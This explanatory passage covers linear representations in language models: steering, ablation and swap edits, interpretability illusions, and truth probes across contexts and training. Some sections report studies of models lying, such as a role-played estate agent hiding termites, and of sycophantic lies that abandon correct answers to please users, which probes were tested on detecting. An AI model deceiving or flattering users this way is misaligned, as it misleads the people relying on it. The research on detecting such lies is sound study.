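All these edits need a candidate direction. The simplest is the mean activation for inputs with the concept minus the mean for inputs without it. Suppose two positive film reviews have the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two negative ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

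The table shows what each edit does to the negative review at *h* = (2, 1). The swap takes its value from the positive review at *h*′ = (3, 5).

| Edit | Formula | Result | Projection onto *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | *h* | (2, 1) | 2 |
| add 2 times the direction | *h* + 2*v* | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |
| project the direction out | *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v* | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| swap | *h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v* | (4.28, 4.04) | 5.8 |

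Adding the vector tests whether the direction can change the model's behaviour. The researcher chooses how strongly to add it, so the edit can create activations that the model never produces by itself.

Projecting the direction out tests whether the model depends on it, but this sets every projection to 0, which isn't always neutral. The two negative reviews have projections of 0.8 and 2, so a projection of 0 makes a review look more negative than either. Setting every review's projection to the overall average, 3.9, removes the information without this side effect.

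A swap uses a value that the model does produce, and it tests a more specific prediction. If the model uses *v* to detect sentiment, its output for the negative review should move towards its output for the positive one.

A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so these tests need random vectors as a control. *Finding features in transformers* reports that difference-in-means vectors for language, programming language and gender strongly affected three models, while random vectors had to be much longer to have a similar effect. For swaps, the random vector should be as long as the edit. Swapping along a random direction is too weak a control, because two activations in a 2,048-dimensional space typically differ along it by only about 1/45 of the distance between them.

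Researchers also need to check for unintended effects. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on two models and found that steering one behaviour could severely disturb others, depending on the method, the model and the behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on three small models and found that the success rate rose and then fell as the strength of the added vector increased. The best strength varied between concepts, prompts and methods, so a test at a single strength can miss a direction that works.

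### A direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, applied all three edits to one concept, sentiment. They wrote short film reviews from a template, in which the adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative, and recorded the activations at the adjective.

They then looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. The first three were the difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, and the first principal component. The fourth sorted the activations into two clusters without using labels and took the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's. The fifth, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73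 to 0.99 with each other, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

The clustering method used only 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, but the resulting directions also picked out emotional words in web text and in a French translation of *Harry Potter*. A word's position along these directions also depended on context. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" started on the negative side and moved to the positive side in later layers. This happened in 78% to 100% of 27 examples of negation, depending on how the researchers found the direction.

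They then swapped the sentiment component between positive and negative reviews in Pythia 1.4B and counted how often the model's preferred answer flipped. Some reviews followed a template with new adjectives, and others were real film reviews from a standard collection.

| Direction | Template reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
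| difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| first principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| random | 0% | 0.6% |

The researchers found all five directions using only templates, but each had some effect on real reviews. The best result was 53.5% when they swapped one dimension, 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. The extra dimensions probably fitted peculiarities of the templates, so this is only weak evidence that one dimension is enough to represent sentiment.

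Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia 2.8B relies on the direction by removing it at every token and layer. They used real reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points. The model apparently stores the sentiment of a phrase at the comma after it, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. In stories about characters who love or hate parties, swapping the information that later tokens take from the commas had about the same effect as swapping the information they take from the phrases before the commas. When the researchers put 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each sentence about a preference, the full stops mattered 15% more than the sentences themselves.

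Subtracting larger multiples of the direction gradually turned the model's continuation of an enthusiastic review negative, and the text stayed fairly coherent. All three edits support the view that these models use something close to this direction.

The direction carries only some of the sentiment information, though. In the part of GPT-2 small that handles the template reviews, swapping only the component along the sentiment direction at the adjective and verb flipped 58% of answers, compared with 97% for swapping the whole activations. Tigges and colleagues suspect the direction might be what several more specific sentiment features have in common. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates a related possibility, using texts that describe the same event but vary in sentiment and in how they express it.

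### Steering towards 512 concepts

A much larger study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in *Science* in February 2026. An early version, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), describes the method used to find directions, a *recursive feature machine*. This non-linear classifier classifies an activation by its distance from labelled examples, giving the nearest ones the most weight.

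After training the classifier, the method computes the gradient of its prediction at each example and finds the direction with the largest average squared slope. If the gradients at two examples are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), their ordinary average is (0, 1), which misses the first axis because the slopes cancel. The average squared slope is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the method chooses (1, 0). It then stretches the space along the directions with the largest average squared slopes, retrains the classifier and repeats.

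Squaring removes the sign, so the result doesn't show which way the concept increases. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) solves this by choosing the sign that makes projections rise with the labels. The edit is still linear, because it adds the same vector whatever the starting activation is.

The non-linear search made little difference to detecting some concepts. In one test of detecting made-up answers with Llama 3.1 8B, combining recursive feature machines from all layers gave 93.8% accuracy, and combining linear probes gave 93.5%. But Beaglehole and colleagues report that their method could steer the model towards some concepts that earlier methods could not.

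The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, expert roles, personas and fondness for particular places. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of a direction for "conspiracy theorist", found from 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When the researchers strengthened this direction in a model that also handles images, the model described a famous photograph of Earth in the style of a conspiracy theorist.

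The study included Llama and DeepSeek models, and steering worked in English, Chinese and Hindi, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. ScienceBlog's *Peeking Inside the Secret Lives of AI Chatbots* reports that the "conspiracy theorist" direction came only from English text but also worked in Chinese. The direction therefore does more than make particular English words more likely.

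The researchers found newer and larger models more steerable. ScienceBlog reports success on about 80% of the concepts in Llama 3.3 70B and 63% in Llama 3.1 70B. These models are the same size, so the difference supports only the claim about newer models. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B is a better comparison for size. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports that the same approach succeeded on 49% of concepts in that model.

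They then raised that 49% to about 95% without changing the model. The original method always took activations from the same token, one of four formatting tokens just before the model's answer. Steering succeeded for 75% of fears and 73% of moods when the activations came from the first of these tokens, and for 10% of fears and 99% of moods when they came from the third.

Half the training prompts began with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. In each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token that attended most to this instruction. This raised the overall success rate to 78%. The rest of the gain came mainly from replacing the yes-or-no labels with how strongly each prompt's token attended to the instruction. An instruction to fear snakes, for example, affects an answer about one's greatest fear more than an answer about the colour of the sky.

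A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for a concept, because the researchers may have looked at the wrong token. Larger models may also appear to do better partly because the same method suits them better. Even when steering works, it is unclear what the vectors represent. They come from comparing prompts with and without an instruction, so a vector for "fear of marriage" could represent playing someone with that fear rather than the fear a user describes.

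### When steering fails or reverses

Steering can also change broader behaviours, such as how readily a model refuses requests, but the average effect can hide many failures. For example, if a vector raises the score of the desired answer by 2 on seven questions and lowers it by 1 on three, the average effect is +1.1, even though steering backfired on 30% of the questions.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict such failures. The study used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun took the difference between the activations for an answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector.

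Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.88, and their average, (2, 0), is close to both. But (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −0.6, and their average, (1, 0), leaves out most of both.

Steering was also more reliable when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. One measure of this separation is the distance between the two groups' average projections, divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. In the film-review example, the averages are 6.4 and 1.4 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.6, so the separation is 5/0.6, or about 8.3. If the standard deviation were 5, the separation would be 1 and the two groups would overlap heavily.

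Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a poor choice of training examples or tokens could also make the differences point in different directions. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) say the reasons steering succeeds or fails remain poorly understood.

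Steering also works better for some types of concept than others. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, emoji use and punctuation style were much harder to steer than more abstract concepts, even though emoji and punctuation are easy to see in text. Some models also counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B could correct itself after steering took its answer off topic. A weak effect on the final answer therefore doesn't prove that a direction had no effect inside the model.

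### Why a successful edit may use the wrong direction

Many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's answer. Suppose later layers read a concept along (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) raises the reading by 1, but so does adding (1, 1.73), even though the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.5. The second vector also changes the activation in another direction, which could cause unintended effects, but a test that measures only the target concept would not tell the two vectors apart. When Braun made steering vectors from seven types of prompt, they worked about equally well but pointed in clearly different directions, so at most one of them could be exactly the direction the model uses.

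*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swaps can mislead even though they keep the projection within its normal range. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers use only the second. Let the activations be (2, 0) for input A and (−2, 0) for input B. Copying A's whole activation into B doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate stays at 0.

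The next swap is only along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The projections are 1.41 for A and −1.41 for B, so the edit adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2) to B. This gives (0, 2), and the new second coordinate can change the output. But that coordinate was 0 for both inputs, so the model was not using it to distinguish them. The swap activates a normally dormant pathway because of a difference between A and B that does not itself affect the output.

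This can easily happen in feedforward layers, which commonly have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives a drink to the other. The model has to predict the recipient's name. Swapping activations along one direction in a feedforward layer seemed to change the model's information about the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

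They found the same problem with factual recall. They also showed that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit to the model's weights. This could explain the earlier finding that such edits can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion would also rule out reasonable explanations. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a representation. In the two-coordinate example, A's activation is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose second coordinates cancel. One could say that the model represents the difference between the inputs along both diagonals, and that the swap changes only one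 of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely that so many feedforward layers contain such cancelling pairs.

More flexible edits make it easier to change the output without finding the representation the model normally uses. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) treats adding a vector as a special case of a broader method. This method converts the activation to new coordinates with a reversible non-linear function, changes one coordinate and converts the result back, so the edit can follow a curve as well as a straight line.

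One useful check is to compare a swap along the direction with a swap of the whole activation. If only the swap along the direction changes the output, the direction may be activating a dormant pathway. Another check is to trace which parts of the model write to the direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction in the residual stream that carried the same information about names, and found that the model did use it. They consider the residual stream less prone to false results than the neurons of a feedforward layer.

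Tigges and colleagues also edited the residual stream in their sentiment experiments, and the simpler methods found similar directions without optimising for an effect on the output. But the direction from distributed alignment search flipped about three times as many real reviews as the difference in means. In GPT-2 small, these two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.87, so a unit vector along the first has a component of length 0.49 at right angles to the second. That component could carry more of the model's sentiment information, or it could activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, a risk they acknowledge.

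## Whether one direction serves in every context, from 2023

Tigges and colleagues derived sentiment directions from template reviews. These directions flipped most template reviews but far fewer real ones. This may be because a model represents the same concept along somewhat different directions in different kinds of text. Researchers can test this by measuring the direction separately in each context and comparing the results.

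### The abstraction score

Neuroscientists developed a measure for this comparison. In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna described recordings from monkeys doing a task whose rules kept reversing. Activity in the hippocampus and two frontal areas represented several abstract variables at once, in an arrangement that allows generalisation from old examples to new ones. Silvia Bernardi and colleagues published the full study in 2020. Their measure, parallelism, is the cosine similarity between a variable's directions in two contexts. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) apply it to artificial networks and call it the *abstraction score*.

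Suppose a network processes red and blue squares and circles, and its average activations are these:

| | square | circle | square minus circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1, 0.5) | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (2, 0, 1) |
| blue | (1, −1, −0.5) | (−1, −1, 0.5) | (2, 0, −1) |

The dot product of the two differences is 4 − 1 = 3, and each has length √5, so the abstraction score for shape is 3/5 = 0.6. The first coordinate depends only on shape and the second only on colour. The third depends on the combination of the two, since it is positive for red squares and blue circles. The score is below 1 only because of this third coordinate.

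The score limits how well a probe trained only on red shapes works on blue ones. Suppose half the distance between the average square and the average circle is *r* times the standard deviation within each group. If the variation is roughly normal, the red probe's error rate on blue shapes is about Φ(−*r* × score), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With *r* = 2 and a score of 0.6, the probe misclassifies 2.3% of red shapes and 11.5% of blue ones. Its error rate on blue shapes would be 50% with a score of 0 and 88% with a score of −0.6. The formula assumes that the cut-off lies midway between the blue groups, and the probe can do worse if it doesn't.

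A probe trained on both colours can use the average difference, (2, 0, 0), and has an error rate of 3.7% for each colour. A score below 1 therefore means that a direction learned in one context works poorly in another, even though a single probe may work in both.

### A direction for truth

Truth has become the main test case, partly because a reliable truth direction could help detect when a model writes something that conflicts with information it contains. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They recorded the activation at the end of each statement and tested whether a probe trained on one topic worked on another.

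In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, one direction often worked across contexts. Probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although the two topics share hardly any wording.

The probes could still have detected how probable a statement is, since true statements are often more probable. But when a statement contains a negation, the false version can be more probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable country is France. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text, and these did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. So the models' activations contain information about truth beyond probability.

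They then used directions from other topics to edit the model's activations for statements about Spanish translations, and asked the model whether each statement was true. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as true ones, or the reverse. Trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference in means scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse in the 13-billion-parameter model. The weights of an ordinary linear probe scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two methods classified these statements about equally well.

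A difference in means between probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor truth detector overall. Probability and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, so such an edit can work on one topic by changing something that merely accompanies truth there.

### What negation does to the direction

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that a truth classifier trained on affirmative statements failed when the statements contained "not". Marks and Tegmark found that, at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along an axis nearly at right angles to the axis for their negations. They also found that the direction from false to true was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in that model, but the same for both in the 70-billion-parameter model.

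In affirmative statements, truth may be correlated with another feature, such as how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use both features, but they conflict on negated statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a model with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

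*μ* + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P,

where *μ* is the average activation for that topic and type of statement. The label *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector *t*_G is a general truth direction, while *t*_P is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation.

Going from false to true adds 2(*t*_G + *t*_P) for affirmative statements and 2(*t*_G − *t*_P) for negated ones. If *t*_G and *t*_P are at right angles and equally long, these two steps are also at right angles, so the abstraction score is 0. If *t*_P is instead half as long as *t*_G, the score is 0.6, as in the example with shapes, where the third coordinate corresponds to *t*_P. If *t*_P is twice as long, the score is −0.6, and a probe trained on affirmative statements gives mostly reversed answers on negated ones. Together, *t*_G and *t*_P can thus produce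 all the patterns that Marks and Tegmark saw.

In LLaMA3-8B, *t*_G ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time across affirmative and negated statements. *t*_P almost always ranked the true statement higher when the statements were affirmative, but almost always ranked the false one higher when they were negated. Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral families.

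The researchers looked for further dimensions by subtracting each topic's average activation, averaging the true and the false statements separately, and applying PCA. Two components accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no clear third component. After the researchers removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics. So a topic can also have its own truth-related directions.

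A classifier based on *t*_G also worked on lies that the model itself wrote. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with hidden termites. The classifier was trained only on simple factual statements, but it correctly classified about 94% of 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The test was small and left out replies that one of the researchers judged ambiguous.

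The balance between the two directions seems to depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes did no better than chance on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance doesn't show that the larger models' directions are perfectly reusable, but the trend matches what Marks and Tegmark found for "larger" and "smaller".

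### Truth beyond simple statements

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on chats. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statements: those true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

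The probes almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Their ranking score was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. They also failed when the user asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instructions. But one probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and domain-specific truth directions exist, and that training on a single domain can miss the general ones.

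A probe trained on two domains together can succeed even if they share no direction. Suppose truth changes the representations of factual statements only along (1, 0) and those of sycophantic answers only along (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) can still read truth in both. A stronger test is to leave one domain out of training and test the probe on it, as Bürger and colleagues did with topics and with sentences joined by "and" or "or".

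*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies directions for correct answers, also found that a direction that works well on one dataset often doesn't transfer to others. Fitting the direction on more than one dataset raised transfer to two sets of questions by 31 and 28 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, but by at most 5.2 points in GPT-2 models. A component shared across datasets therefore seems easier to find in some models than in others.

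Ying and colleagues also looked for a better predictor of transfer than ordinary cosine similarity, which counts every dimension equally even if the activations barely vary along it. Their version weights each dimension by the variance of the test data along it. For example, probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −0.6. If the activations vary independently along the two axes, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92.

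Weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, which makes this result less surprising. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly always right, any probe that gives similar readings must be mostly right too. Still, the result is a practical reason not to treat low cosine similarity as proof that two probes detect different things.

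Steering the model by adding domain-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, but adding the general direction slightly reduced its performance. The general direction may therefore be one that a probe can read but the model doesn't use to decide what to write.

### Changes during a conversation

Even within one topic, the preceding conversation can change a truth probe's output. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activation for each possible answer and trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to questions asked without any prior context.

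The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings on new science questions also reversed. This could mean that the probe had detected the answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one. So they trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, which meant each probe's direction had to separate facts correctly in both.

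The new probes' readings also reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions related to the topic. Readings for general facts stayed roughly the same. In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

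Particular statements had moved from one side of the direction to the other. The direction had not simply rotated or reversed for everything, since the same probe still worked on general facts. The direction may represent what is true from the point of view of the role the model is playing, which usually agrees with the facts. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. The changes were much weaker after the model wrote a science-fiction story, where the fiction was explicit.

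Lampinen and colleagues saw somewhat weaker changes in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4-billion-parameter version. Making a model larger may therefore make its truth direction more consistent across topics and also more responsive to the conversation. In separate steering experiments, the same edit sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The researchers tested only a few conversations and did not establish how the changes happen.

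### Changes after further training

Further training can also change how directions relate to each other. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes trained on factual and logical kinds of truth had a ranking score of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter original models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe trained on sycophantic lies could still detect them in the chat models, so the models still contained information about these lies, but that information had less in common with the information about other kinds of falsehood.

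Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. In each version, a single direction perfectly separated reasoning problems from factual questions. But the direction computed after training had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original. That is well above the 0.03 typical of random directions in 1,024 dimensions, but low enough that a fixed direction could become unreliable during training. The directions may also reflect the wording of the prompts rather than reasoning, because a classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored 0.99 out of 1.

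A probe can score lower in a new setting because the inputs are less informative, even if the direction has not moved. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. In new conditions, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the maximum share explainable from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. A simple baseline that used only the studies' reported errors explained 0.01 in the original conditions and 0.09 in the new ones. The probe therefore recovered 78% of the gap between the baseline and the maximum at first and 82% in the new conditions, which suggests that the network represented precision as well as before.

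### Why training produces shared directions

Next-word prediction does not explicitly require a concept to have the same direction in every context. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training favours a shared direction for truth because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that can detect a falsehood can therefore better predict the rest of the text. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a direction.

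Yibo Jiang and colleagues give a more general argument in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They treat each word as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, so "king" and "queen" differ only in sex, as do "man" and "woman". Suppose the male word is 1.5 times as likely as the female one in every context that doesn't reveal the sex. Then the two words' logits must differ by log 1.5, or about 0.41, for both pairs. The step from the output vector of "queen" to that of "king" therefore has the same dot product with the last activation as the step from "woman" to "man" in every such context, so the two steps can differ only in dimensions that these activations don't use.

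In real text, the odds of "king" and "queen" vary with the subject, so the other half of the argument uses gradient descent, the standard procedure that gradually adjusts weights to reduce the error. When a context reveals the sex, the probability of the wrong word should be zero. Softmax never produces exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the gap between the two words' logits. If the activations for the two sexes stay fixed, training pushes the steps between the words in all pairs towards a common direction.

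For example, suppose the steps for two pairs start at (0.3, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.10. If training adds (10, 0) to both, they become (10.3, 0.8) and (9.8, 0.1), and their similarity rises to 0.998. Jiang and colleagues prove that the similarity approaches 1 in the limit. The proof covers only a simplified part of the training problem, at the last layer, and real models stop training long before the limit.

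In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that because parts of a transformer read the residual stream through fixed linear maps, any information that such a map extracts must lie in the same subspace in every context. They also trained a small transformer, with a non-linear output layer instead of the usual linear one, to do division in modular arithmetic. It reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%.

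This supports the idea that linear outputs encourage linear representations. But the argument is about readouts, and a fixed readout doesn't require a fixed shift. For example, in a network with one axis per drawing, a fixed set of weights can read size perfectly even though the abstraction score for size is 0. Of the two arguments, only Jiang and colleagues' gives a reason for the shifts to point in the same direction.

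### Frequent facts and rare ones

If training creates shared structure gradually, that structure should be clearest where the model has seen the most examples. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using relations such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. Much as Sakata and colleagues did for hierarchies, they fitted a linear map from subject to answer for each relation, using eight examples. They then used the map to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar.

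In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers occurred together. Success rates were above 90% once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The threshold was about 2,000 for another model, GPT-J. Relations that passed the threshold early in training usually had a good map by then.

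The shared map worked much less well for companies and their chief executives than for countries and their cities. It worked even less well for stars and their constellations, which occurred together only about 21 times on average. When given examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits with the shared map succeeded only 44% of the time. So a model can correctly recall many facts of one kind without representing them in one consistent way.

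These results are correlations, and common relations may also be simpler in other ways. A shared linear map is a looser requirement than a shared direction, because it can stretch and rotate each subject's activation instead of adding the same vector to each. But the pattern fits the earlier results on word vectors, where consistent patterns in word counts produce consistent steps.

### An exact law for the final score

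Yang and colleagues calculate how reusable a direction becomes when a network learns two yes-or-no concepts. The abstraction score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the squared size of the part that depends on the combination, divided by the squared size of the part that depends on shape alone. In the opening example, ν = 0.5²/1² = 0.25, so the score is 0.6.

The inputs have a ν of their own, and so do the targets, which are the outputs the network learns to produce. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the score at the end of training is

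(1 − √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)).

If ν is 0.25 for the inputs and 0.04 for the targets, the square root of their product is 0.1 and the final score is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, which is between the inputs' score of 0.6 and the targets' score of 0.92. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, ν is 0 for the targets and the final score is 1, regardless of the inputs. If each of the four combinations of shape and colour has its own label instead, ν is 1 for the targets and, with ν still 0.25 for the inputs, the final score is 0.33.

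In deeper linear networks, the targets count for more. With *L* hidden layers, the square root becomes ν_inputs^(1/(*L*+1)) × ν_targets^(*L*/(*L*+1)), which gives these scores for the last hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Targets with ν = 0.04 | A separate label for each combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| very many | 0.92 | 0 |

Directions therefore become more reusable with depth only if the targets are more consistent than the inputs. In the last column, the score falls towards 0, as in neural collapse.

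The score can also be higher during training than at the end. A network that starts from small weights learns shape before the combinations if shape is the stronger pattern in the inputs and targets taken together. The score then rises close to 1 and can stay there for a long time before the network learns the combinations. This period is longer when the initial weights are smaller, so a direction may look perfectly reusable partly because of when training stopped.

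Non-linear functions tend to make directions less reusable. Suppose two neurons receive *s* + *c* and *s* − *c*, where *s* is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and *c* is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Before ReLU, the step from circle to square is (2, 2) for both colours, so the cosine similarity between the red and blue steps is 1. After ReLU, the step is (2, 0) for red shapes and (0, 2) for blue ones, so the similarity drops to 0.

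This is an extreme case, but Yang and colleagues prove that ReLU and several similar functions cannot increase a positive score in very wide networks that satisfy the proof's symmetry assumptions. Training with ReLU also makes the final score depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even targets with ν = 0 no longer guarantee a score of 1 if the combinations are stronger than shape in the inputs.

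To test the effect of non-linear functions in full-sized models, they removed GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, from the feedforward network just before the activations they measured. In the image model DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, they measured 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, using 80 word pairs each, and the score rose for all 18. Probes worked as well or better in new contexts for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

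These tests support the result about non-linear functions but not the formula for the final score, which assumes a much simpler network. Results from small image classifiers qualitatively matched the predictions about depth and initial weights. The theory also suggests that later stages of the brain's visual system should have higher scores because they are closer to behaviour. In recordings from macaques, Yang and colleagues found higher scores in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area, for whether a picture showed something natural and whether it showed something with limbs.

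## Concepts that form circles and curves, from 2024

The abstraction score suits concepts with two values, such as square and circle. The month of the year has twelve values, and December leads back to January. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that language models arrange the months and the days of the week in circles.

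### Why one axis is not enough

If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, no single axis preserves their calendar order. On a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees and each later month 30 degrees further round, January is at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5) and December at (0.87, −0.5). February and December both project to 0.87 on the axis through January, so you can't distinguish them on that axis. An axis tilted by 5 degrees towards February gives every month its own value, but in the order January, February, December, March, November, April and so on.

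The circle has no single vector for "one month later" that can be added to every month either. The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), and the step from July to August is (0.13, −0.5), so their cosine similarity is −1. The step from April to May is at right angles to both. However, a single linear map, a rotation by 30 degrees, takes every month to the next by sending (*x*, *y*) to (0.87*x* − 0.5*y*, 0.5*x* + 0.87*y*).

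### Finding circles in a list of directions

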